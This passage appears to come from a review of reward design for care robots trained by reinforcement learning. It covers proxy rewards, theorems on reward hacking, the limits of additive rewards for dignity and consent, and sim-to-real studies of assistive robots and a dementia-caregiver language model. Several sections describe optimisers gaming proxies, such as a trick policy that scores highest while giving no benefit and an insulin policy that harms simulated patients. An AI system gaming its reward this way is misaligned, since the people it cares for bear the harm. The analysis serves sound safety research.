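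The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Statisticians later found other conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox. But *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) observes that confirming these conditions in one study rules out the paradox in the next only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same. That requirement is hard to meet in robotics, where researchers often retrain policies and each new policy can earn the return in a different way.

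### What happens to a good that the reward omits

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm searches for whatever behaviour increases the proxy, so the proxy is also a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose score depends on only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the robot keeps raising its score as far as it can.

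They proved that if this process settles, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If any of an attribute were left, the robot could give up a little more of it to raise its score. For example, a feeding robot might have 40 minutes at lunch to divide between delivering food and letting the person rest, talk and choose the next bite. The benefit is the square root of the food minutes plus the square root of the other minutes, so each extra minute of either adds less than the one before. The reward counts only the food minutes.

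| Minutes for food | Minutes for rest and choice | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 6.3 |

If the robot starts at 10 minutes, pursuing the reward improves lunch at first. A researcher who checked at 20 minutes would conclude that the reward worked. By 30 minutes the gain is gone, and at 40 minutes the person is worse off than at the start.

The loss is limited here because rest can't fall below zero minutes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Under two assumptions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough. Diminishing benefits like those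 in the lunch example help satisfy the first assumption.

Pain and fear can get very bad, so the second assumption is plausible for physical care. The model's claim that goods constantly compete is less convincing. A steadier spoon delivers more food and is more pleasant, so the reward and the person's comfort may rise together for a long time before the robot has to sacrifice one for the other.

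### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and no change to the robot's policy that increases the proxy can reduce the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because a plan that cleans fewer rooms never scores higher than one that cleans more. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 while cleaning both other rooms scores 0.

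Such lucky omissions disappear when the robot can also act at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy must then rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives all policies the same score. The simplest version of the argument uses a coin:

1. Suppose that return and benefit agree on which policy is best and which is worst. A robot can toss a weighted coin before each attempt and follow the best policy if it lands heads and the worst if it lands tails.
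2. Take any third policy. Some weight of the coin gives the same average return as this policy, and some weight gives the same average benefit.
3. Say that the weights are 60% heads for return and 50% for benefit. A coin with 55% heads then has a lower return than the third policy but a higher benefit, so the proxy is hackable.
4. The only escape is for the two weights to be equal for every policy, which means that return and benefit rank all policies identically.

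The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with nearly the highest return, or only those that hardly ever act at random.

This result is limited by its strict definition of hackability. A single reversal anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before anyone relies on it.

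The theory is also more favourable when there is only a finite list of policies, such as a dozen finished feeding policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that there is then always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' patterns of behaviour not all lie on a single line between two extremes. The result does not guarantee that a designer has found such a proxy. The 2026 paper also extends the theory to flawed simulators and finds no matching guarantee for them, even on a finite list. Care simulators have flawed models of people, so testing only a few policies gives researchers little reassurance.

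### Correlations that optimisation breaks

Training hard on a proxy can destroy its correlation with benefit, which most people would accept in place of unhackability. Suppose that five policies have returns of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and benefits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the correlation is exactly 1. A team then trains a sixth policy hard on the same reward, and it reaches a return of 80 through a trick that gives the person a benefit of 0. The correlation across all six policies is about −0.11.

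The problem is harder to see in a larger sample. With 100 ordinary policies, 20 of each kind, adding the trick policy lowers the correlation only to about 0.85, which most researchers would call strong. But the policy with the highest return is still the trick policy, which provides no benefit. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* proposes a measure of the same problem in medicine called surrogate regret, which is the outcome lost by choosing the treatment rule that is best for the surrogate instead of the one that is best for the patient. In this example, the regret is 0 with only the ordinary policies and rises to 5, the largest benefit any policy provides, when the trick policy is added.

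*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. The definition starts from a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This correlation is across moments in one policy's behaviour, whereas the example above compares whole policies, but optimisation can break both in the same way.

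They tested the definition in five environments, including a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in which a policy gives insulin. The true reward measured the patient's health, and the proxy put a priority on saving money on insulin. The two correlated under the reference policy. These are the median true rewards, where closer to zero is better:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72,600 |
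| Trained on the proxy alone | −599,000 |
| Trained on the proxy, staying close to the reference in its actions | −74,800 |
| Trained on the proxy, staying close in actions and the situations they lead to | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43,400 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous, but the same proxy became useful with a constraint that kept the policy close to a reference policy. The better constraint compares how often the two policies end up in each situation, rather than how similar their actions are. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so that its actions look almost the same, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A robot that offered slightly less water at every drink could do similar harm.

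Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the real improvement:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. The correlation is r, and χ² (chi-squared) is 0 when the new policy behaves exactly like the reference and grows as it spends more time in situations that were rare under the reference. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² = 1.44, the true reward must rise by at least 0.35. If χ² rises to 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25 and improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound is also below zero if χ² stays at 1.44 but r is only 0.5.

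The formula doesn't apply to a policy that does things the reference policy never does. The robot that threw simulated patients towards a wheelchair is an example. No amount of data on ordinary lifts could show that distance to the chair is a good proxy during a throw.

A sensible reference for a care robot would be the behaviour of skilled caregivers. Shibata and colleagues' reward for copying recordings of human helpers already encourages the robot to behave this way, though without this guarantee. Applying the formula would require knowing r, and so measuring the true reward during the reference care. A designer who is unsure which proxy to trust could follow *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which trains the policy against a set of proxies that plausibly correlate with the true reward.

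### Whether care is a sum of momentary rewards

Skalse's and Laidlaw's theorems both assume that the true goal is itself a reward that can be added up moment by moment. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed this way, but it is not obvious that good care can.

The hypothesis is trivially true in one sense. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that a designer can reward any fixed way of behaving by giving +1 when the robot does the desired thing and −1 when it doesn't. But this designer would have to know the ideal action in every situation. Real robots also always fall short of the ideal, so a useful return has to rank imperfect policies as the care recipient would.

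Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a sum of rewards can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. One of them, continuity, can fail when dignity is at stake. Suppose a robot could provide a quick and dignified lunch, a slow and dignified lunch, or a lunch during which it leaves the person undressed in front of visitors. Continuity requires that, at some probability of the humiliating lunch, the person would be indifferent between the slow lunch and a gamble between the quick lunch and the humiliating one. Someone who would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk, has a preference that no sum of rewards can represent.

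A very large penalty doesn't solve this. If a meal is worth 20 points and exposing the person loses 1,000, the robot will still go ahead whenever the chance of exposure is below 2%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single reward can combine several goals only as a sum with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, it can't express "protect dignity first, and only then save time", or "keep discomfort below this limit and then deliver as much food as possible".

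Maximizing average return can also favor a less reliable robot. A policy with an even chance of scoring 11 or 0 has a higher average return than one that always scores 5, but a person who depends on the robot for every meal may well prefer the reliable one. Skalse and Abate showed that, in general, redesigning the reward cannot build in the usual forms of risk aversion.

How much this matters depends on what people want. Most of us accept small risks of embarrassment whenever we eat in a restaurant, which suggests that we value dignity highly but will often trade some of it for other things. In that case, a weighted sum may be adequate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a possibility that is harder to handle, which is that some values are incomparable. A person may be unable to say whether bathing alone with a robot is better or worse than bathing with a kind stranger,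 and may not regard them as equal either, but a return still has to rank them.

Consent poses two problems, one of which has a fairly easy solution. The same stroke of a washcloth is welcome after a yes and an assault after a no, but a reward that depends only on the positions of the cloth and the arm is the same in both cases. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that likewise don't depend on earlier events. One of its examples can be adapted to feeding. Suppose a person is happy to take two bites from the left or two from the right, but hates it when the robot switches sides. The rewards for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, because each total includes the first and second bites from each side once. The two good patterns therefore can't both score higher than the two bad ones.

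The solution is to give the robot a memory. The designer can then penalise switching sides if the robot's record of the situation includes which side it used last, and washing without consent if the record includes whether the person has agreed.

Memory helps less directly with the other part of consent, which is that the person must always be *able* to stop the robot. A robot can violate this even when nobody tries to stop it, for instance by pinning the arm that would reach for the button. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal because they concern what is possible, not just what happens. They proved that a designer can write an equivalent ordinary reward for any single, fully known environment, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward works in all environments. A designer could list every position in one bedroom from which the person can still reach the button, but that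 list would be wrong in the next home.

These limits apply to a single additive score, not to reinforcement learning as a whole. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms that handle strict priorities, thresholds, risk aversion and some modal requirements. A team that used one of these algorithms would have more than one number to report and could not sensibly summarise the robot's care by its return.

### When a proxy is good enough

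Under the same theories, an incomplete reward can sometimes serve people well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a suitable proxy for the rewarded attributes is exactly as good as the full goal if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Narrow tasks come closest to meeting this condition. Scratching an itch takes seconds and affects little else, and a person who can speak can say "higher" or "stop". Bathing also affects warmth, privacy and sore skin, so a reward based on wiping omits far more that the robot can damage.

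Updating the proxy often can also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that pursuing a proxy built from the attributes that currently matter most leads to real improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy, and can still be switched off by that person. In a care home, this might mean adjusting the reward after each week's feedback instead of setting it once before the robot arrives.

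Hard limits on harm can remove the worst policies from the search. A cap on force would prevent a robot from trading a painful jab for a little less spilled food, whatever the reward weights. But Laidlaw and colleagues observe that the designer then faces the difficulty of choosing the right constraints, and a force cap does not help a person who is cold or frightened.

Another option is to optimise the proxy less strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the designer specifies the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that when an agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, some imperfect proxy produces better results than the status quo, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Today's feeding arms are closer to the limited case, although a robot with limited capabilities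 can still hurt someone.

How far optimisation can safely go depends on the errors in the proxy. If the return equals the benefit plus an error, a policy with a very high return probably has a high benefit too, provided very large errors are rare enough. If huge errors are more common than huge benefits, the policy with the highest return probably scored so well because of an error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as large errors become more common, hard optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. A simulator bug worth thousands of points is this kind of error, since no meal is thousands of points better than another.

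In practice, flawed proxies do not always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some published cases, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed. The return keeps rising when this happens, so a team that wants to stop training in time has to measure the benefit separately throughout.

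## Simulation-trained robots tested with real people

To find out whether a return reflects any benefit, researchers eventually have to let the robot help a real person, which is risky when the robot has only practised in simulation. In 2020 Erickson and colleagues avoided this risk with Assistive VR Gym, where the robot exists only in software and can't hurt anyone. A real person wears a virtual-reality headset and holds a controller in each hand, and a simulated body copies their movements.

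Four women and four men took part, all able-bodied and aged 19 to 24. They sat in a real wheelchair for feeding, drinking and scratching, and lay on a real hospital bed for bathing. The PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, and the Jaco, a single robotic arm, each helped with all four tasks. For every task, each robot had an original policy, trained on simulated people who held still, and a revised policy, trained on more varied simulated people. Each person did 16 trials of 20 seconds, one for each combination of task, robot and policy. Erickson and colleagues told people what to achieve, such as drinking from the cup, but not how to do it.

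### Which robot did better

The table shows the average return and success rate of each original policy. The simulation figures come from 100 attempts each, and the figures for real people come from one trial with each of the eight participants.

| Task | Robot | Return, simulation | Return, real people | Success, simulation | Success, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | PR2 | 103 | 122 | 77% | 100% |
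| Feeding | Jaco | 82 | 37 | 75% | 63% |
| Drinking | PR2 | 380 | 502 | 59% | 75% |
| Drinking | Jaco | 144 | −92 | 32% | 0% |
| Scratching | PR2 | 62 | 25 | 35% | 25% |
| Scratching | Jaco | 218 | −69 | 48% | 0% |
| Bathing | PR2 | 85 | −87 | 13% | 0% |
| Bathing | Jaco | 118 | −126 | 28% | 0% |

In simulation, the Jaco earned higher returns than the PR2 at scratching (218 to 62) and bathing (118 to 85). With real people, the PR2 scored higher on all four tasks. Someone choosing a robot for scratching by its simulated returns would have picked the Jaco, which failed with all eight people. In one trial it moved its arm behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the itch.

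In simulation, the robot with the higher return also had the higher success rate on every task. The same was true with real people, except at bathing, where neither robot succeeded with anyone. The link between return and lasting benefit therefore failed at the step from simulated people to real ones.

The PR2 did better at feeding and drinking with real people than in simulation, perhaps because a real person can lean towards a spoon. The robots' positions also affected the comparison. Erickson and colleagues used an optimisation method to decide where the PR2 should stand, whereas the Jaco had a fixed mounting.

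Participants also rated their agreement with four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the robot helped successfully, that they felt comfortable with how it helped, that they would feel safe if it were real, and that it moved at an appropriate speed. For bathing with the original policies, the average rating for success was 1.2, close to the lowest possible, even though the Jaco's simulated bathing return of 118 was higher than the best return in the original Assistive Gym experiments with a still person (109.0).

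### Torso height and bending at the waist

Pilot tests with members of the laboratory had already pointed to the cause. The simulated man and woman each had one fixed height and a waist that never bent, whereas real people have longer or shorter torsos, and they lean. Erickson and colleagues trained the revised policies on simulated men with torsos of 50 to 70 centimetres and simulated women with torsos of 44 to 64 centimetres. They also started each attempt with the waist joints turned by up to 10 degrees either way, and kept the rest of the training the same.

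With real people, the Jaco's return rose from −69 to 95 for scratching and from −92 to 199 for drinking. Its average success rate across the four tasks rose from 16% to 37%, and the PR2's from 50% to 55%. Feeding did not improve. Bathing returns rose from −126 to −16 for the Jaco and from −87 to −18 for the PR2, but neither robot wiped off enough markers to succeed with anyone. The Jaco now had a higher return than the PR2 for scratching (95 to 36) and a slightly higher one for bathing, so on all four tasks the two robots ranked in the same order with real people as in the original simulation.

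On average, participants disagreed that the original policies had helped successfully and agreed that the revised ones had. They also rated the revised policies significantly higher for comfort and safety, but not for speed. In simulation, however, the two sets of policies earned about the same returns and success rates. A team that looked only at simulated returns would have had no reason to choose the revised policies, which people rated much better.

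A simulation might still have found the problem. Erickson and colleagues do not specify whether both versions faced the same simulated people. If they tested each version on the kind of people it had trained with, the revised policies earned the same return on a harder test. Running the original policies on simulated people with varied torsos might have exposed the fault without a headset. But the researchers would first have needed to know that torsos mattered, and they learned that by watching real people.

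Afterwards, the researchers compared the participants' bodies with the simulated ones. Torso heights differed significantly from those in the original simulation (p < 0.001) but not from those in the revised one (p = 0.29). With only eight people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of a good match. The participants' torso heights also ranged only from 51 to 58 centimetres. Someone who slumps far to one side after a stroke could be outside the range of both simulations.

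### What eight people can show

Eight people are enough to reveal a large drop in success rate. If the Jaco's true success rate at scratching had been 48% with real people, as in simulation, the chance of it failing with all eight would have been about 1 in 190. The evidence from bathing is weaker, because a policy with a true success rate of 28% would fail with all eight about once in 14 tests. The drop from 28% to zero could therefore conceivably be chance, although the fall in average return from 118 to −126 makes that less plausible.

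Eight people are too few to rank the robots with much confidence. The PR2 scratched successfully for two people and the Jaco for none, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Erickson and colleagues give average returns without saying how much the returns varied. Three of the revised policies' success rates also need caution because they are 42% or 45%, while one trial for each of eight people should give a multiple of 12.5%.

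The ratings are stronger evidence because they pool all the tasks and both robots. But everyone practiced with the revised policies, so they may have learned to cooperate with those policies in particular. Participants also didn't feel a spoon or a washcloth, so their comfort ratings reflect how it felt to watch a robot approach.

### Pulling sleeves onto real arms

Robots trained in simulation have since touched real people, most often to dress one arm. In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning with a reward that mainly measures how far the sleeve has travelled up the arm. Distance along the upper arm counts five times as much as distance along the forearm, to encourage the robot to turn at the elbow. Smaller penalties discourage high force and getting too close to the skin. The force limit is in simulator units, which do not correspond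 to newtons. If the distances are in metres, the penalty for bringing the gripper within a centimetre of the arm is only as large as the reward lost when the sleeve is 2 millimetres lower on the upper arm.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 29 each went through 30 trials with five garments, holding their right arm still in one of five poses. In the 425 trials with the main policy, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm on average. A trial counted as a success only if the sleeve covered a marker four-fifths of the way up the upper arm. Only 57% of trials met this standard, and in the rest somebody would have to finish pulling up the sleeve.

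Wang and colleagues' simulation correctly predicted which of two policies would cover more of people's upper arms, and roughly by how much. Their main policy combined 27 policies, each trained on a narrow range of arm poses, and they compared it with a single policy trained on all the poses. In simulation, the combined policy covered 68% of the upper arm and the single policy 34%. In matched trials with people, the figures were 74% and 26%. People also tended to agree that the combined policy had dressed them (a median of 6 out of 7) and to disagree somewhat that the single policy had (a median of 3). But this was an easy case, since the single policy had trouble getting past the elbow.

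The combined policy succeeded in all 50 mannequin trials, but less often with people who held a similar pose. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because some people's arms were unlike any in training and because people moved without noticing. They also found that the simulated cloth was stretchier than the real garments. In simulation, the robot could pull the sleeve too high above the arm and still dress the person, but a real sleeve caught.

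Participants rated their agreement with only one statement, "The robot successfully dressed the garment onto my arm". The median answer over the 425 trials was 5, or "somewhat agree". Most participants had sore arms after 30 trials, but the questionnaire had no item on comfort.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, dropped the requirement that participants hold their arms still. People who need help with dressing often can't keep an arm in place for long. The simulator became unstable when cloth touched a moving arm and didn't model the cloth's forces realistically, so the researchers first trained a policy in simulation on still arms. They then recorded it dressing eight people who moved their arms, and used these 192 recordings to train it further.

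The second stage needed a reward that worked outside the simulator. Hao and colleagues used a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets pictures and text, to judge which of two pictures better showed a jacket on an arm. They fitted a reward function to these judgements and to a rule that later pictures are better than earlier ones, then added a penalty for force. The people in the pictures did not contribute to the judgements.

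Twelve new participants aged 21 to 39 then tried the finished policy while waving, using a phone, scratching their head or making other movements. The sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. Participants typically answered "agree" when asked whether the robot had dressed them, whether its force was appropriate, whether the process was comfortable and whether the robot coped with their movements. The same policy without the second stage got lower ratings, and the difference was significant for every question except the one about coping with movement.

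Hao and colleagues had also tested their method by training a policy in one simulator and moving it to another. The second simulator correctly predicted that their method would beat the alternatives, but it was wrong about which movements would be hard. These are the shares of the upper arm that the sleeve covered for two movements that appear in both tests:

| Movement | Second simulator | Real people |
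|---|---|---|
| Lowering the arm | 70% | 40% |
| Scratching the head | 35% | 73% |

The likely reason is that a real sleeve hides a lowered arm from the camera, and some people pulled down hard on the narrow, inelastic garments. So a simulator can be useful for choosing the right policy and still be misleading about when that policy will fail. A person whose arm tends to drop would need to know about this failure.

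The latest work has moved away from returns. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dressing in Motion* that reliable dressing is hard to specify with a reward function and that learning from physical demonstrations is more natural. They trained their robot to copy 210 demonstrations in which a person steered it by remote control. They then tested it and several alternatives with nine people over 252 trials, and asked about comfort and freedom of movement. The sleeve covered 88% of the arm on average, and their method got the best ratings for both. They trained separate policies for simulation and reality, so the study doesn't test whether simulated results carry over. It does show that robots can now dress people fairly well without using a return as a proxy.

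### A bath for one person, and handing over a water bottle

The RCareWorld team's physical test of bathing was much smaller. Ye and colleagues report that the policy succeeded in four of five attempts, compared with 99% of the time in simulation. Five attempts are too few to show whether the policy performed worse outside the simulator, since a 95% confidence interval for the real success rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

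The test conditions also favoured the robot. Ye and colleagues chose someone whose body dimensions resembled those of the simulated care recipient and put markers on the person's shoulder and elbow for the camera to find. They excluded failures caused by misreading those markers. They put coloured gel on the skin for the robot to wipe off, but they counted reaching the elbow without exceeding the force limit as success, whether or not the gel came off. They report no ratings from the person.

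Even when a robot completes its task with a real person, the person may want something that the success rate doesn't measure. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) measured success separately from agency, or how much people use their own abilities to reach their goals. Its method uses scores from standard occupational-therapy tests to predict how far a person can move their arm, so that the robot can decide, for instance, where to hold out an object. The method does not use reinforcement learning to control the robot.

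A robot that puts a water bottle right by someone's hand will rarely fail, but it leaves the person little to do. If it holds the bottle further away, the person can reach for it but might not get there. Liu and colleagues simulated this choice in handing over objects, stretching exercises, dressing and bathing. When the robot made more optimistic predictions about the person's reach, the person had more agency but the task succeeded less often. A return based only on success would favour a robot that made pessimistic predictions.

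Liu and colleagues then tested real handovers with five people from a group aged 20 to 30, who wore resistance bands to imitate limited movement. The robot offered each person a TV remote, a prescription bottle and a water bottle. The personalised method gave people a significantly stronger sense of agency than a simple rule that assumed a short reach, and it had significantly more successful handovers than a rule that assumed a long reach. It made no significant difference to comfort. The researchers also treat more active physical participation as a benefit, but someone who is exhausted at the end of the day might disagree.

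### Who took part

| Study | People | Ages | People with disabilities | Contact with the robot, per person | What researchers asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues | 8 | 19–24 | None | 16 trials of 20 seconds, in virtual reality | Success, comfort, safety, speed |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 | 19–29 | None reported | 30 trials in 1 to 1.5 hours | Success |
| Hao and colleagues | 12 | 21–39 | None reported | 22 trials of a minute or two | Success, force, comfort, coping with movement |
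| Sun and colleagues | 9 | Not reported | None reported | 28 trials | Comfort, freedom of movement |
| Ye and colleagues | 1 | Not reported | None reported | 5 trials | Comfortable range of force, beforehand |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 20–30 | None; resistance bands imitated impairment | 9 handovers, plus a few to compare methods | Agency, effort, safety, comfort, personalisation |

These studies tested their robots on 52people in total. None reports a participant with a disability, and nobody whose age is known was over 39. Starting with young, healthy people is safer because they can pull an arm free or tell the researchers to stop, and they are less likely to be injured if something goes wrong. But they are also easier to help because they can hold an arm up for a minute, lean towards a spoon, and feel when a sleeve is pulling too hard.

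Imitating an impairment makes participants a little more like care recipients. An occupational therapist who worked with Liu and colleagues confirmed that measurements taken with the resistance bands closely resembled care recipients' limitations. Hao and colleagues used large arm movements to represent tremors and muscle spasms. Neither method reproduces chronic pain, fragile skin or the experience of needing this help every day.

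The questions were also narrow. Most concerned how one trial went, and participants were not asked whether they would want the robot to do it again, which is central to acceptability. These studies therefore test whether success in simulation carries over to people, and they provide a little evidence about comfort, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that success leads to acceptance or lasting benefit.

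### Does simulated success predict real success?

Outside care, researchers have tested this step far more thoroughly. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common robot laboratories. SIMPLER reverses the usual direction by taking policies trained on data from real robots and testing them in simulation, because testing on real robots is slow and expensive. If the simulated scores predict the real ones, researchers can compare many policies cheaply.

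*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses three measures of how well simulation predicts the real success of robot policies that take in pictures and written instructions. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates rise together along a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely they agree on the order of the policies. The third, mean maximum rank violation, also accounts for how much a mistake in the order matters. For each policy, researchers find the largest gap in real success between it and any policy that the simulation wrongly placed above or below it, then average these gaps over all the policies.

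Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time in reality. If the simulation swaps the top two, the policies' worst gaps are 5, 5 and 0 percentage points, and the average is about 3. If it swaps the bottom two, the gaps are 0, 45 and 45, and the average is 30. Both simulations put one pair in the wrong order, but only the second might lead someone to choose the 30% policy over the 75% one.

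Recent studies mostly find that simulated results are a good guide to real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success on three tasks. *DREAM* (2026) found that simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones in nearly every case, but comparisons between policies still held. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality, and also a strong correlation between the two.

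Some of these simulators are neural networks that generate video of what the robot's actions would lead to. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one whose videos were given to the language model GPT-5, which judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The resulting success rates were within 2.41 percentage points of the real ones on average.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared SIMPLER's scores for five policies with their published results on real robots. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulation ordered eight of the ten pairs of policies correctly.

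Even a high correlation can hide the mistakes that matter to a buyer. In the virtual-reality study, the original policies' eight simulated success rates correlate with the eight real ones at about 0.86, close to WorldComposer's figure. The correlation is high largely because feeding was easier than bathing in both settings. Yet the simulation gave the wrong robot the higher success rate for scratching. Mixing weak and strong policies also raises a correlation, and *DREAM* and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* both included versions at different stages or amounts of training. A care home choosing between two finished feeding robots would find them harder to compare than a half-trained policy and a good one.

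These studies also involve objects rather than people. The robots push blocks, thread ropes, pick up mugs and pack fruit, and researchers can put a real mug exactly where the simulated one stood. They can't position a person so precisely, and a person may lean forward or lose patience. The studies mostly compare success in simulation with success in the real world, so a strong result shows that one predicts the other at the same task. It doesn't show whether the return predicts simulated success, or whether real success makes anyone's life better.

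Simulation may predict harm less well than success. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared simulated and real results for robots handling objects, using twelve matched pairs of figures. The correlation was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The simulation correctly predicted which of two policies would commit more violations in only two of six comparisons. The simulated accidents were realistic, however. One policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the physical robot. A designer could therefore use the simulation to learn what kind of accident to expect, but not how often it would happen, which a person would want to know before letting the robot feed them.

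## Whether rewards agree with the judgement of care recipients and caregivers

A robot can finish a task with a real person in a way that the person dislikes. To find out whether a reward function accounts for this, researchers can ask people to judge examples of care and check whether the reward ranks those examples in the same order. The closest such test involves conversation without a robot body. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to talk to people with dementia as a caregiver would. They intend it as a practice partner for caregiving students, not for use with patients.

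### Rewarding a caregiver for calming a simulated patient

A second language model, DemMA, plays the patient, who may insist, for example, on having already taken a pill when the records show otherwise. After each remark from the caregiver model, DemMA writes a reply and adds labels for the patient's movements, expression and sounds. Fixed rules convert these labels into two levels, each from 0 to 3:

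- **Distress:** a severe sign such as crying counts for 3 points, a milder one such as sighing or fidgeting counts for 1, and a smile subtracts 1.
- **Resistance:** the level is 3 if the patient pushes the caregiver away or throws something, 2 for a verbal refusal, 1 for hesitation and 0 otherwise.

At each turn, the caregiver model earns one reward for each level:

distress reward = previous distress − current distress

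resistance reward = previous resistance − current resistance

Song and colleagues reward the change in a patient's distress rather than its level, so that the model does not lose points because a patient starts out upset. If distress goes from 3 to 2, stays at 2 and then drops to 0, the rewards are 1, 0 and 2. Their sum depends only on the first and last levels. A caregiver who drives a patient from 2 up to 3 before calming them to 0 earns the same total as one who calms them steadily from 2 to 0, though the patient would surely notice the difference.

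Rewarding a fall in resistance also raises a problem of consent. A patient who answers "I don't want to" when offered a bath has refused it, yet the caregiver model gains points if the patient then gives in. Training also includes three scores from an AI judge that reads the whole conversation, covering progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's state at the end. The progress score gives credit for postponing the task to a time the patient accepts, but it does not treat a final "no" as a good outcome in itself.

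The safety veto relies on an AI judge that checks for four kinds of violation: agreeing with a dangerous plan, proposing something dangerous, permitting a dangerous act, and pressuring a patient who is already distressed. For each scenario, the training program runs ten conversations and ranks them on every reward. A turn's combined ranking score normally lies between −5 and 5, but if the conversation contains any violation, every turn in it scores −16. No amount of calming can offset that, so safety takes strict priority, which a weighted sum of rewards can't express. The veto applies only during training, and the trained model still committed violations in 2.1% of test conversations, compared with 7.6% for the best of the other training methods.

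### How closely the reward matched people's preferences

Song and colleagues then calculated how much distress and resistance fell over each test conversation, and correlated these decreases with a care-quality score called PACES and with people's preferences. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| | Care-quality score | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in distress | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Fall in resistance | 0.55 | 0.51 |

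The human preferences came from six caregivers and four experts, who compared pairs of written dialogues and chose the better one or called it a tie. Three of them judged each of 400 pairs. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the raters often disagreed, no reward could have matched them all, and correlations above 0.5 are respectable. Still, a correlation of 0.58 means that the fall in distress accounts for only about a third of the variation in the preference ranking (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

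Raters disagreed partly because they valued different things. They agreed well (0.78) when they compared the trained model with a small untrained one, but less well (0.43) when they compared it with GPT-5.4, a fluent general-purpose model. In those close comparisons, some raters gave more weight to natural conversation and others to calming the patient and moving safely towards the care task.

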